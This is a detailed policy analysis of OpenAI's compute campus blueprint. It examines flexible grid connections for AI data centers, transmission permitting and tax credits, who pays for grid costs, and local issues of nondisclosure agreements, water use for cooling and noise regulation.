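If the grid is that tight for 50 hours a year, the campus gives up 50 GWh (1,000 MW × 50 hours), or about 0.18 percent of the roughly 28,000 GWh it would use running at full load all year. If it waited a year for upgrades, it would lose the whole 28,000 GWh, while 15 years of these cuts would total 750 GWh. A developer in a hurry should take the flexible connection even if it turns out to need several times as many cuts.

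The industry has only recently accepted this. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that about a year earlier another large company was still defending the "five nines", the idea that a data center must be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. He didn't think anybody was still defending it.

The number of hours is the hardest thing to settle. As other customers connect, the spare capacity shrinks, and 50 hours of cuts a year could become 300. A developer will want a cap on the hours, but the utility may not want to promise one when it doesn't know who else will connect. OpenAI says it will negotiate how much each campus cuts, how quickly and for how long. Data centers and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*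 (Trabish, 2026), published in Utility Dive.

### How a campus can cut its draw

The simplest method is to do less computing for a while. Developers save the state of an AI model at intervals during training, so they can pause a run and resume it later. They can also run the chips more slowly. But this leaves expensive hardware idle. If a 1,000 MW campus costs $40 billion, a typical industry figure, and lasts five years, each idle hour wastes about $900,000, and 50 idle hours a year waste about $46 million. Chatbot users want answers within seconds, so a campus that mostly serves users can postpone less work than one that mostly trains models.

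An operator can instead send the work to another site. This suits user requests, which are small and independent, but a training run spread over tens of thousands of tightly connected chips is hard to move. The other site also needs idle chips and a grid that isn't strained by the same heat wave.

Batteries let the computers keep running. To replace 1,000 MW for four hours, a campus needs 4,000 MWh of storage, which would cost about $1 billion at an illustrative price of $250 per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the cost of the campus. But a winter storm can strain a grid for days, much longer than a four-hour battery lasts. The campus also has to recharge the battery when the grid has power to spare.

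On-site generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Most data centers already have diesel generators for blackouts, so using them is the cheapest option for many sites. But neighbors breathe the exhaust, which contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and a grid often needs relief on hot, still afternoons when smog is already bad. Federal air rules limit emergency engines to 100 hours a year outside emergencies, including testing. Gas turbines are cleaner than diesel engines but still emit nitrogen oxides. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents fought the turbines that the AI company xAI ran at its data center before the county granted an air permit in July 2025. xAI used them as a main source of power, so they ran far more than 50 hours a year.

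Households get the same relief whether a campus cuts its draw from the grid by running diesel generators, using batteries or postponing computing, but diesel exhaust affects the people next to the campus. A rule that rewards all these cuts equally will tend to favor diesel. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the hours that generators may run for this purpose, or by giving priority to campuses that use the other two methods.

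### How much flexible demand the grid could take

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke, contains the best-known estimate. The researchers used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95 percent of US peak demand. To each area they added a hypothetical customer that uses a constant amount of power all year, except when total demand would exceed the area's past summer or winter peak. They then calculated how large that customer could be if it lost no more than a given share of its annual electricity use.

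| Share of annual use given up | New demand the grids could take | Average hours with some cut, per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The 76 GW in the first row is about a tenth of the country's peak demand. Giving up 0.25 percent of annual use is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, but the new customers would spread the cuts over about 85 hours and usually keep at least half of their load running.

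The study shows how much energy the existing system could supply under favorable assumptions. It leaves out transmission inside each area, so a campus behind an overloaded line might not be able to use spare capacity elsewhere. It also treats the past peak as a level the grid can supply at any time in that season. But utilities shut plants down for maintenance in spring and fall because demand is low, and a campus that runs all year makes those shutdowns harder to schedule.

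The spare capacity can also run out. The study found room for 18 GW in PJM if new customers gave up 0.5 percent of their use, while PJM expects its summer peak to grow by 66 GW in the ten years to 2036. Flexibility might cover the first few years of that growth, but the region will need new power plants for most of the rest. National Taxpayers Union's *Speed to Power* argues more broadly that flexible demand is "not a silver bullet" and that significant technical and regulatory obstacles stand in the way of its full potential. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, would rather let private companies build separate power systems for data centers.

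### What field trials have found

The trials so far are encouraging but very small. In May 2025, Emerald AI, a start-up whose software adjusts computing to the needs of the grid, tested it on 256 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The software sorted jobs by how much slowdown their users would tolerate, then slowed or paused the most tolerant ones. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports that the cluster cut its power by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand, and that the jobs stayed within their agreed limits.

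In December 2025, Emerald AI and the utility National Grid ran a second trial on 96 newer GPUs in London. Over five days they simulated more than 200 grid events, and the cluster cut its power use by up to 40 percent. Google worked with the public utility in Omaha, Nebraska, to reduce the power demand of its machine-learning work during three real grid events in 2024, but didn't publish how many megawatts it cut.

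At about a kilowatt per chip, the Phoenix cluster cut its draw by less than 100 kilowatts, while the Georgia agreement calls for a cut at least ten thousand times as large. The software may well work on a bigger cluster, since it schedules the same kinds of jobs. It is less certain whether a campus has enough work that can wait, and how the local grid would handle a gigawatt of demand switching off and on again. Bitcoin miners in Texas provide some evidence about the grid, having switched off more than 1,000 MW during a heat wave in July 2022, according to their trade association. But that cut was spread over many sites, and miners can stop at any moment without breaking commitments to customers.

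EPRI is organizing more tests with Google, Oracle, Nvidia, Emerald AI and several utilities. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes how the participants delay computing during hours of grid stress while still meeting their contracts with computing customers, and add batteries for longer events. In September 2026, Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launched a consortium for flexible data centers, which Deutscher cites as a sign of the industry's interest. The consortium could help write the common guidelines that were missing in June. But its founders sell the chips, the computing and the software, so utilities and regulators will need their own test results before they rely on a campus to cut demand during a blizzard.

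### Texas has made some cuts mandatory

Texas passed the best-known law on curtailing power to large customers, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It applies to new customers of 75 MW or more on the grid run by ERCOT, the state's grid operator. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT had ordered blackouts that left more than four million homes and businesses without power.

A large customer that connects after 2025 must have equipment that lets its utility cut it off when ERCOT orders blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell a customer whose backup generators cover at least half of its demand to switch to them or use less power. The law directs the state's utility commission to set up a voluntary program that pays large customers to cut demand before an emergency develops. The law also requires a fee of at least $100,000 for a connection study, ten times the minimum in AEP Ohio's tariff.

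The Texas rules would make households less likely to lose power, because the utility can disconnect a data center before it disconnects a neighborhood. OpenAI proposes that the data center get a faster connection in return, but the Texas rules don't promise one. If a campus cuts its demand only in emergencies, the utility may still have to build for the campus's full load on an ordinary busy day. A flexible connection reduces what the utility has to build only if the contract covers every hour when the grid would otherwise be short of capacity.

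FERC is also promoting flexibility through its proceeding on large customers. Customers ordered off the grid will often burn diesel, and neither Texas nor FERC has settled how to treat pollution from backup generators.

### What slows transmission lines

A flexible connection makes better use of existing lines, but a region that keeps adding campuses will eventually need new lines. In a 2024 proposal on transmission, OpenAI said planning, permitting and payment "may represent the greatest obstacle" to expanding energy for AI, FedScoop reported.

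Planning is slow because utilities and regional grid operators plan mainly for their own territories. A line between two regions could lower prices in both, but usually neither region's planners are required to propose it. A utility may also prefer a small local project, on which it earns a return without competing for the work. In 2024, FERC ordered each region to plan at least 20 years ahead, but the order did little for lines between regions.

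Permits are slow because each state that a line crosses usually has to approve the route. A state in the middle may get towers but no power, so it has little reason to agree. FERC can approve an interstate gas pipeline over a state's objection, but it has had much weaker powers over electric lines. Lines that cross federal land also need a federal environmental review. For example, developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and didn't begin construction until 2023.

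Then the states and utilities have to agree on who pays. Courts require each group's share to be roughly in line with its benefits, but estimates of a line's benefits over 40 years depend on guesses about fuel prices and future demand. Everyone involved has a reason to underestimate their own benefits.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress has already acted on part of OpenAI's request. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). OpenAI can't take much credit for the law, because four senators from both parties released the bill at the end of September, five weeks before the blueprint and after four years of failed attempts (Heatmap News, *The Senate’s Big Bipartisan Permitting Deal, Explained*, 2026).

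The law gives agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for a full environmental impact statement. After an impact statement, agencies have 90 or 120 days to decide on the remaining permits, depending on whether they took part in the review. FERC has 18 months, until June 2028, to issue a single rule on planning generation and transmission together. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports these deadlines. The law also expands federal authority over interstate transmission, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). This expansion is directly relevant to the problem of states that refuse a line.

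The White House Council of Economic Advisers found that recent impact statements took 4.2 years on average, so a two-year limit could save a lot of time. The council projects that household electricity bills would fall by $178 to $251 a year if agencies meet the deadline. They may not, because Congress set the same one-year and two-year limits in 2023 but let agencies extend them. Even if they do, the regions will have to rewrite their plans after FERC issues its rule, and companies will then need years to build the lines. A campus that opens in 2029 will probably run on today's grid and whatever is already under construction.

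It is also unclear what kind of power the new lines will carry. Gearino and Lavelle (2026) reported in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* that advocates of both clean energy and fossil fuels supported the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. Portuondo (2026) noted in Politico's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the Democrats who wrote the bill, wanted more renewable projects, which Trump has not been keen to support.

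Local opposition may be the next obstacle. Haq (2026), in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation*, writes that a growing number of communities are fighting solar, wind and transmission projects because they fear that data centers will benefit at residents' expense. Haq, who runs the clean energy advocacy group CleanEcon, calls this spillover alarming. Such opposition gives OpenAI a practical reason to want the electricity cost rules it recommends, since a county that trusts that its electricity bills will stay the same has less reason to block a power line.

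### What happened to the clean electricity credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits to almost any new power plant that emits no greenhouse gases. A developer that met certain wage and training rules could claim either 30 percent of the plant's cost or about 3 cents for each kilowatt-hour over its first ten years. The credits were to last until at least 2032.

In July 2025, Congress cut back the clean electricity tax credits in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A wind or solar project now qualifies only if its developer began construction by July 4, 2026, or finishes it by the end of 2027. The first deadline has passed, so few new wind and solar projects can still qualify. Nuclear, geothermal, hydroelectric and battery projects can get the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, but the law bars many projects with ties to China, including some that use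 too many Chinese components.

The effect is large but smaller than many advocates feared. In *Glass Half Full*, a commentary from an energy policy center at MIT, Bermel (2026) simulates that from 2025 to 2035 the country would add 74 percent as much clean capacity and 71 percent as much clean generation under the current policy as under the earlier one. The earlier scenario also includes environmental regulations that the current one leaves out, so the tax law accounts for only part of the gap. Bermel nonetheless expects the cuts to raise energy prices and lead developers to cancel projects.

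As of early December 2026, Congress had not restored the credits. The permitting law deals with environmental reviews, transmission and nuclear licensing, and the only tax provision in EconoTimes' summary concerns survivors. Any bill still pending expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both houses and may well pass a new bill, but it would need the signature of the president who approved the cuts or a two-thirds vote in each house.

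Restoring the credits would also do little for a plant that can't connect to the grid. Haq cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count of more than 1,700 GW of solar, wind and storage projects waiting for connections in 2025. Developers have historically built less than a fifth of the capacity in these queues, so the figure greatly overstates how much will be built. Even a fifth would be about 340 GW, more than a quarter of the country's existing capacity. This makes transmission the more urgent of OpenAI's two requests to Congress. The credits matter most for projects that have a connection but would lose money without them.

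Instead of waiting for grid connections, some data center developers had proposed more than 115 GW of off-grid gas plants by October 2026, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview that Haq cites. One is a 7.6 GW Amazon project in West Texas. In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, Pomerantz (2026) writes that it would probably become the country's largest single source of carbon emissions if Amazon builds all of it. An off-grid campus doesn't raise anyone's charges for power lines, but it doesn't help pay for existing lines either. Pomerantz would offer data centers faster access to the grid if they pay for their power in ways that benefit everyone, which is close to what OpenAI proposes.

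### Who would pay for each request

The burden of a flexible connection falls mostly on the campus, which loses computing time or buys batteries. Other customers can benefit substantially. If a campus in PJM reliably cuts its demand by 1,000 MW at the peak, and PJM plans for the lower demand, the region needs to buy 1,000 MW less capacity, which is worth about $119 million a year at the latest auction price. The lower demand also keeps the price that everyone else pays from rising as much. The request for flexible connections is the only one of the three that clearly fits the principle that data centers pay their own way.

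OpenAI's Compute Campus Policy Blueprint asks for easier grid connections and for incentives to reduce demand at times of peak stress. Other customers would normally fund those incentives. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. Part of that came from reselling power it had bought in advance. A campus that has already received an earlier connection in return for its flexibility has less of a claim to a second reward. A commission could limit any payment to the amount that the cuts in demand save other customers, and pay nothing for cuts that the connection agreement already requires.

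Flexibility can also let a campus avoid paying for the grid it uses, if the state divides transmission costs by demand in a few peak hours and the campus uses less power in those hours. Texas has used four intervals a year, one in each summer month. Senate Bill 6 required the Texas commission to review this method. Any state that adopts OpenAI's recommendation should also review its method, and perhaps charge for the lines according to contracted capacity or use over the whole year.

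Utilities might lose money too, since they earn no return on a substation that a flexible campus makes unnecessary. Pomerantz expects investor-owned utilities to resist such reforms at least as much as data center developers do.

The December law makes large computing customers pay all the costs of new transmission lines that regulators assign to them. How well this protects other customers depends on how regulators assign the costs. Suppose a $2 billion line would serve several new campuses and also make the grid more reliable for everyone. If regulators assign 40 percent of the cost to the campuses, other customers pay $1.2 billion. That is fair if they get $1.2 billion in benefits. But if the region would never have built the line without the campuses and the other benefits are small, households are subsidizing data centers even though the campuses have paid everything the law requires.

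Federal taxpayers would pay for the clean electricity credits. A 1,000 MW campus running at full load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If new wind farms generated that much and claimed the credit of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Treasury would give up about $263 million a year for ten years. Some of that money would reach the campus through cheaper power contracts. OpenAI's promise to pay its own way concerns electricity customers, so it doesn't formally conflict with a subsidy from taxpayers, although most households are both electricity customers and taxpayers.

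Supporters of the wind and solar credits usually argue that any qualifying plant would receive them, whoever buys the power, and that more supply lowers prices for everyone. That is a reasonable case for the credits as energy policy, but a weaker one for them as relief during the peak hours that make campuses expensive to serve. Solar panels produce nothing on a dark winter morning, and the 2025 law largely kept the credits for batteries and nuclear plants, which can help at that hour. Congress could restore the wind and solar credits and still ask large data centers to pay the full price of their power by denying the credits for electricity sold to them under long-term contracts. OpenAI would then lose much of its direct benefit from the request, though it would still gain from a grid with more power.

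## Siting, secrecy and public reporting on water, power and noise

Electricity costs affect a whole region, but people next to a campus also live with its noise and may share its water supply. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI recommends that governments limit developers' nondisclosure agreements with public officials and that every developer report publicly on water, energy, noise and hiring. How much this helps residents depends on whether they get the information before their local government votes on the project.

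### From land purchase to operation

A developer usually starts by looking for electricity. It finds a transmission line or substation that might have capacity, then a few hundred acres nearby with access to water and fiber. An agent or a newly created company buys options on the land, which are rights to buy it later at a fixed price, so the developer loses little money if the project fails. Meanwhile, the developer asks the utility for a study and approaches the county's economic development office. Officials often sign a nondisclosure agreement then. This stage can last a year or more, and most of it requires no public notice.

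The public stage begins when the developer applies for rezoning or a special permit. The local government then has to announce the application and hold hearings, usually before a planning commission and then the elected board. Residents may have only a few weeks to read the traffic, water and noise studies, while county staff may have known about the project for a year.

If the zoning code already allows data centers on the land, no vote is needed. The developer can build "by right", which means that staff must approve any plan that complies with the code. Loudoun County, at the center of Virginia's data center cluster, allowed this in many places until March 2025. OpenAI's planned site in Georgia is in a warehouse development that already had industrial zoning, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*.

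| Stage | What residents can usually find out | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Land search and early talks | Very little, perhaps that an unfamiliar company bought farmland | Limits on NDAs |
| Zoning and permits | The application, the studies filed with it and the hearing dates | Limits on NDAs |
| Construction | Building plans, traffic and the contractors' names | Reporting on hiring |
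| Operation | Whatever they can see and hear, plus any data the operator publishes | Reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring |

Residents have often learned about data center projects very late. *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes three cases. In Tucson, Arizona, Amazon's cloud division and the developer Beale Infrastructure negotiated a $3.6 billion campus under nondisclosure agreements for nearly two years. People in Shreveport, Louisiana, first heard of a $12 billion Amazon investment when the governor announced it. In Memphis, residents learned about xAI's data center a few weeks before it began operating.

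Tucson is the most instructive of these cases because the city still had a decision to make when the details became public. Soon afterward, in August 2025, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, a step the developer, Beale, needed to get city water. Beale then pursued the project outside the city limits with a design that uses much less water. The episode shows why residents want to know about a project early, and why a developer might prefer to delay telling them.

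### What the blueprint leaves to local law

The recommendations that EconoTimes, Deutscher and Sataua describe do not cover zoning, site selection, setbacks (minimum distances between a building and its neighbors) or a community's right to refuse. In an August 2026 letter to Texas, OpenAI (2026) said it would work with host communities on noise, light, traffic, land use and setbacks, with protections specific to each site. This promise covers its own projects, and the passage gives no distances. Under the compact, residents will also be involved while plans can still change, which is weaker than a right to stop the project.

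A community's power to refuse a data center depends on state and local law and on the kind of approval the developer needs. An elected board has the most freedom when the developer needs a rezoning, because the board is then changing the law for that land. It has less freedom with a special permit, because a court may order it to approve the permit if the applicant meets the standards in the code. If the zoning already allows the project by right, the board doesn't vote on it.

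A local government's refusal may not stop a data center. Saline Township, Michigan, is the site of a data center for Oracle and OpenAI, although its board voted in September 2025 against rezoning the farmland. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a type of land use. Michigan law limits a community's power to ban a use entirely when there is a demonstrated need for it. The township settled the next month and allowed the project in return for conditions and payments to local causes. A township of a few thousand people can hardly afford a long lawsuit over a project worth billions of dollars, so it may settle even if it has a good case.

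Larger or better-prepared governments have done more with similar powers. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project because they didn't know which company was behind it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Transparency*, a guide to disclosure rules. Atlanta won't reconsider a rejected application for 24 months, which keeps developers from wearing down opponents by reapplying. In Prince William County, Virginia, a judge voided the rezoning for a huge data center complex in August 2025 because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

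The blueprint does not address zoning. This helps communities in one way, since OpenAI could have asked states to override local boards. But a state could adopt the whole blueprint and still override them. A county that wants a 1,000-foot setback, or wants to vote on every large data center, has to write that into its code before a developer files an application, because in many states a developer with a valid permit or a sufficiently advanced application can build under the old rules.

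### How common NDAs are, and why companies want them

NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies, which hide the developer's identity. Five elected officials told NBC that an NDA prevented them from discussing a project with their constituents. According to the AI Now Institute, Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center. Neither count is a random national sample, but together they suggest that the use of NDAs extends beyond a few developers.

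The practice continued in 2026. In *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals*, Hawkins (2026) reported for NPR that nondisclosure agreements with several state and local officials had kept residents from learning about negotiations over a project in Boyce, Louisiana.

Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. Landowners who learn that a technology giant needs their field will raise the price. A competitor that learns of the site may request the same grid capacity. Detailed floor plans and the routes of power and fiber lines could help someone attack the building. Developers also argue that openness would affect their negotiations over tax incentives, but a county might see that as a reason for openness, since secrecy makes it hard to compare offers with its neighbors.

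Most of these reasons stop applying well before a vote. Once a developer has options on all the land it needs, the owners can't raise the price. Once it has a place in the utility's queue, a competitor gains less by learning about the site. Security justifies withholding a floor plan, but not the expected water use. Microsoft has pledged to stop requiring NDAs with local governments, as Noël notes, which suggests a large developer can manage without them.

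### What OpenAI's NDA limits would allow

Reports differ on what the compact promises about NDAs. Deutscher writes that OpenAI pledged not to use them and to seek only narrow protections instead. According to Sataua, OpenAI will not require officials to sign one "as a condition of discussions or negotiations". Sataua's more specific version would still let OpenAI offer an NDA that officials could decline, though a small county that badly wants the project may feel pressure to sign. In both versions, OpenAI can still ask for confidentiality on security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information".

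"Competitively sensitive" could cover a great deal. A competitor can estimate how many chips a campus has from its power demand and learn something about its cooling from its water use. A developer could honestly call both figures sensitive, although they are what neighbors most want to know. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep a newspaper from getting records of how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the records were trade secrets. (The AI Now Institute says Google sued, but the city did, and Google paid the legal costs.) The city gave up after 13 months and released the records.

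OpenAI's proposed reporting rule would solve part of this problem. If state law requires a campus to publish its actual water and electricity use, an operator can't easily claim that those figures are secret. But the rule applies only once the campus is running. The exceptions matter during negotiations, when officials have only projections. A state that adopts the recommendation should therefore say that projected water use, power demand and noise are never confidential. The AI Now Institute recommends listing these items as public, along with the value of tax abatements, job numbers and the name of every company involved.

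Some existing local rules are stricter than OpenAI's proposal. Big Rapids Township in Michigan prohibits its employees and elected officials from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, permits NDAs, but they expire 90 days before any vote, and the county must then disclose all the details. Tucson requires developers' documents to be public 90 days before any public meeting on a data center.

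Lawmakers in at least ten states have introduced bills to restrict or ban NDAs in data center deals, according to Noël. Noël wants states to ban them for all public employees, fine officials who sign one, and make officials and developers disclose their existing agreements. Such a ban would not allow the exceptions for business information in OpenAI's proposal.

Pima County's deadline seems the best of these models because it protects a developer during land purchases and still gives residents three months to study the project before the vote. Banning NDAs lets officials discuss a project but doesn't require them to. Most states' public records laws already let governments withhold trade secrets, and many also protect ongoing economic development talks, so a county that bans NDAs could still keep a project quiet until the hearing.

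The reported recommendation also doesn't mention shell companies. When a developer applies through one, officials may not know who will use the data center, so they can't tell residents even if they haven't signed an NDA. Sometimes the developer doesn't know either, because it applies for permits before it has a tenant. The AI Now Institute would have cities reject an application if the developer can't account for the data center's projected resource use. Noël would let a developer without a tenant proceed but require it to name the operator as soon as possible.

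### How cooling uses water

Evaporative cooling is a cheap way to remove the heat that a data center's electricity turns into. Warm water runs through a tower, where some of it evaporates and the rest returns to the building cooler. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a campus cooled entirely this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters, or 0.39 gallons, per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A campus drawing 1,000 MW would evaporate about 9.4 million gallons a day.

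The campus would have to take in more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and replaces it. If the operator lets minerals build up to four times their original concentration, replacing the drained water raises the total by a third, to about 12.5 million gallons a day. Water managers call the total "withdrawal" and the evaporated part "consumption". The drained water can return to a river through a treatment plant.

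A typical American household uses about 300 gallons of water a day, so 9.4 million gallons is enough for about 31,000 households. OpenAI compares the same campus's electricity use to that of 700,000 households. A small city's water system may well be unable to supply such a campus, but for a large metropolitan area, electricity is usually the bigger problem.

In closed-loop cooling, the liquid that runs past the chips stays in sealed pipes, which the operator fills once and tops up occasionally. But the heat still has to leave the building. A campus can use millions of gallons of water a day if the loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower outside, and almost none if radiators and fans release the heat into the air. How much water OpenAI's promise to prefer "closed-loop or low-water" cooling saves therefore depends on the water plan for each site, and residents have reason to ask how many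 gallons the campus is expected to use on the hottest day.

Cooling with air takes more electricity, particularly in hot weather, because the operator may have to run chillers (large refrigeration machines). If this added 5 percent to the demand of a 1,000 MW campus on a hot afternoon, the grid would have to supply another 50 MW when it has the least to spare. In PJM, that capacity would cost about $6 million a year at the latest auction price. Newer AI hardware reduces this extra demand. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its latest systems can run on water at 45°C (113°F), and outdoor air can cool water to that temperature without chillers in most climates.

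Power plants use water too. A gas plant with an evaporative tower consumes roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, and a nuclear plant with one consumes nearly 700, while wind turbines and solar panels need almost none. Even if the campus needed the extra 50 MW all day, supplying it would consume about 240,000 gallons at a gas plant or 800,000 at a nuclear plant. Air cooling would save up to 9.4 million gallons at the campus, so it saves a lot of water overall, and a dry region with spare electricity should probably insist on it.

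Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed another 211 billion. The second figure is large partly because the researchers counted evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, much of which would happen anyway. But a campus with no evaporative cooling can still cause substantial water use at the power plants that supply it.

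### What measured water use looks like

Google publishes water figures for individual sites, and they vary enormously. Its data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 1 billion gallons in 2024. Its air-cooled site in Pflugerville, Texas, consumed about 10,000 gallons that year, less than a tenth of what one household uses. The sites also differ in size, but not by enough to explain a ratio of 100,000 to 1. In The Dalles, records released by the city show that Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total.

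Virginia's legislative research agency found in 2024 that most data centers in the state use about as much water as a large office building or less, and that a few use far more. Opponents who expect every data center to drain the local reservoir are therefore usually wrong, but a county can't tell from the average what its own project will do. The proposal in Shreveport, for instance, was to sell Amazon up to 5 million gallons a day, nearly twice the average daily use in Council Bluffs. (A contract maximum is normally higher than average use.)

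An annual report for each site would let residents compare actual water use with the developer's projection, and someone could check the reported figure against the local utility's meter readings. But an annual total doesn't show peak daily use, and a city has to size its pumps and treatment plant for the peak. A campus that uses 365 million gallons a year might take a steady million gallons a day, or it might take 3 million on a July day, when people are also watering their lawns, and almost nothing in winter.

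Residents would also need to know where the water comes from. Using a million gallons of treated wastewater has little effect on the drinking supply, but pumping the same amount from a shrinking aquifer could dry up nearby wells. A report that covers only consumption at the site would also leave out the water used by the power plants that supply it. An annual electricity total gives little indication of the campus's peak demand or whether it cut its draw when the grid was short of power. Operators already measure all of this, so reporting monthly totals, the highest day and hour, and the source of the water would fill most of these gaps with little extra work.

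### Why data center noise is hard to regulate

Most of a data center's noise comes from the fans and chillers that remove its heat, which run day and night and get louder in hot weather. Transformers hum at 120 hertz and multiples of it. Diesel generators are much louder but usually run only for tests and outages. They run more often if a campus uses them to relieve the grid, so flexible connections can increase both noise and pollution.

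Gas turbines that supply power on site run most of the time. In *Noise pollution from data centers is coming*, Eggers (2026) reported for Nashville's public radio station that noise may be reaching dangerous levels for people near xAI's campus on the border between Memphis and Mississippi. The border makes it harder to complain, because neighbors on one side may have to go to a government on the other. Developers plan dozens more projects with on-site gas power in the next few years.

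Regulators measure sound in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 sounds about twice as loud. Doubling the number of identical machines adds 3 decibels. If one chiller produces 45 decibels at the nearest house, 50 of them at the same distance produce about 62. In open country, the level from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the 50 chillers would produce about 56 decibels at twice the distance and 50 at four times. Setbacks therefore make a large difference, and a study of only the first building can underestimate the noise from the full campus.

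Most local limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which count low frequencies less because human ears are less sensitive to them. At 63 hertz, the weighting subtracts about 26 decibels, so a 70-decibel hum measures about 44 dBA and meets a typical limit of 55. But neighbors may hear it indoors, because walls and windows block low frequencies poorly. C-weighted decibels (dBC) subtract less than 1 decibel at 63 hertz, so the same hum measures about 69 dBC. A large gap between the two readings is a sign of low-frequency noise. A regulator can also set a separate limit for each frequency band, which is more precise but takes better equipment to enforce.

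Many noise ordinances predate large data centers and mainly address parties, barking dogs and construction. Some exempt air-conditioning equipment, which makes most of the noise that a data center's neighbors hear. Prince William County had such an exemption when residents near Amazon's data centers in Manassas began complaining of a constant hum in 2022. A limit of 55 dBA may also be too high for rural areas, where the background level at night can be 35 dBA or lower and a steady 50 dBA would be very noticeable.

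### What an independent noise study needs

Reports also differ on when OpenAI would publish these documents. Deutscher reports that OpenAI will share construction plans and noise projections before construction begins. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI will publish construction plans and independent noise studies before operations begin, with annual publication afterward. The noise projections and the independent studies are probably separate documents with separate deadlines. Deutscher's date for the construction plans makes more sense, since the plans would be of little use to neighbors after construction.

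Neither deadline guarantees that residents see anything before the zoning vote, which can come months before construction. Virginia's research agency recommended that the state expressly allow local governments to require a sound study before they approve a data center. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill to require such a study for homes and schools within 500 feet of a large site, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. States that adopt OpenAI's reporting proposal could require every developer to report before local governments approve its project.

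A useful noise study starts by measuring the background noise at the nearest homes over several nights, before construction makes that impossible. The consultant then models the finished campus on a hot night with all the cooling equipment running, and separately with the generators on. The results should cover low frequencies and give levels at bedrooms and schools as well as at the property line. After the campus opens, someone has to repeat the measurements at the same places.

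The timing of those later measurements can greatly change the result. A study just before operations begin would find a quiet site, because few of the chips are running yet. An annual study on a mild spring day could also miss a noise problem. A better rule would require measurements in summer at close to full load, and again whenever the campus adds a building. The developer can pay for the study, but the local government should choose the consultant, because a consultant chosen by the developer depends on developers for future work.

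Any noise limit has to come from a local ordinance or a permit condition, because neither the compact nor the blueprint includes a decibel limit in the published accounts. A developer could complete a noise study, report 65 dBA every year and comply fully. The AI Now Institute recommends that local governments keep the right to revoke a permit or an occupancy certificate when a data center breaks its conditions, and notes that some cities will need to raise the maximum fines in their codes. A threat to close a $40 billion campus over fan noise is not credible, so fines that grow each day are probably more useful.

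### How the reporting proposal compares with other rules

Several governments and groups have already specified what data centers should report. A California bill, AB 1577, would require data centers to report monthly to a state agency as a condition of getting a permit, and the AI Now Institute calls it a strong example. In 2025, Virginia legislators introduced a bill to create a statewide clearinghouse funded by developers. Since 2024, the European Union has required reporting from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment.

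| Rule or proposal | What operators would report | How often | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Water, energy, noise and hiring | Yearly, if states copy the compact | The public |
| California's AB 1577, as introduced | Energy, water, waste heat and on-site generation | Monthly | A state agency |
| AI Now Institute's proposal for states | Energy, water, noise studies, tax incentives, jobs and wages | Monthly for energy and water | The public, on a state website |
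| European Union rules | Energy, water, waste heat and efficiency measures | Yearly | Regulators; the public sees mostly national totals |

OpenAI's proposal covers noise, which AB 1577 and the European rules leave out. It would also give residents information on the site next to them, whereas the EU database mostly publishes country-level figures. Its main weakness is the frequency of reporting. OpenAI's existing commitment in Ohio is narrower than the blueprint. It promises a yearly report on local hiring, community investment, water use and project-related energy use, but does not list noise.

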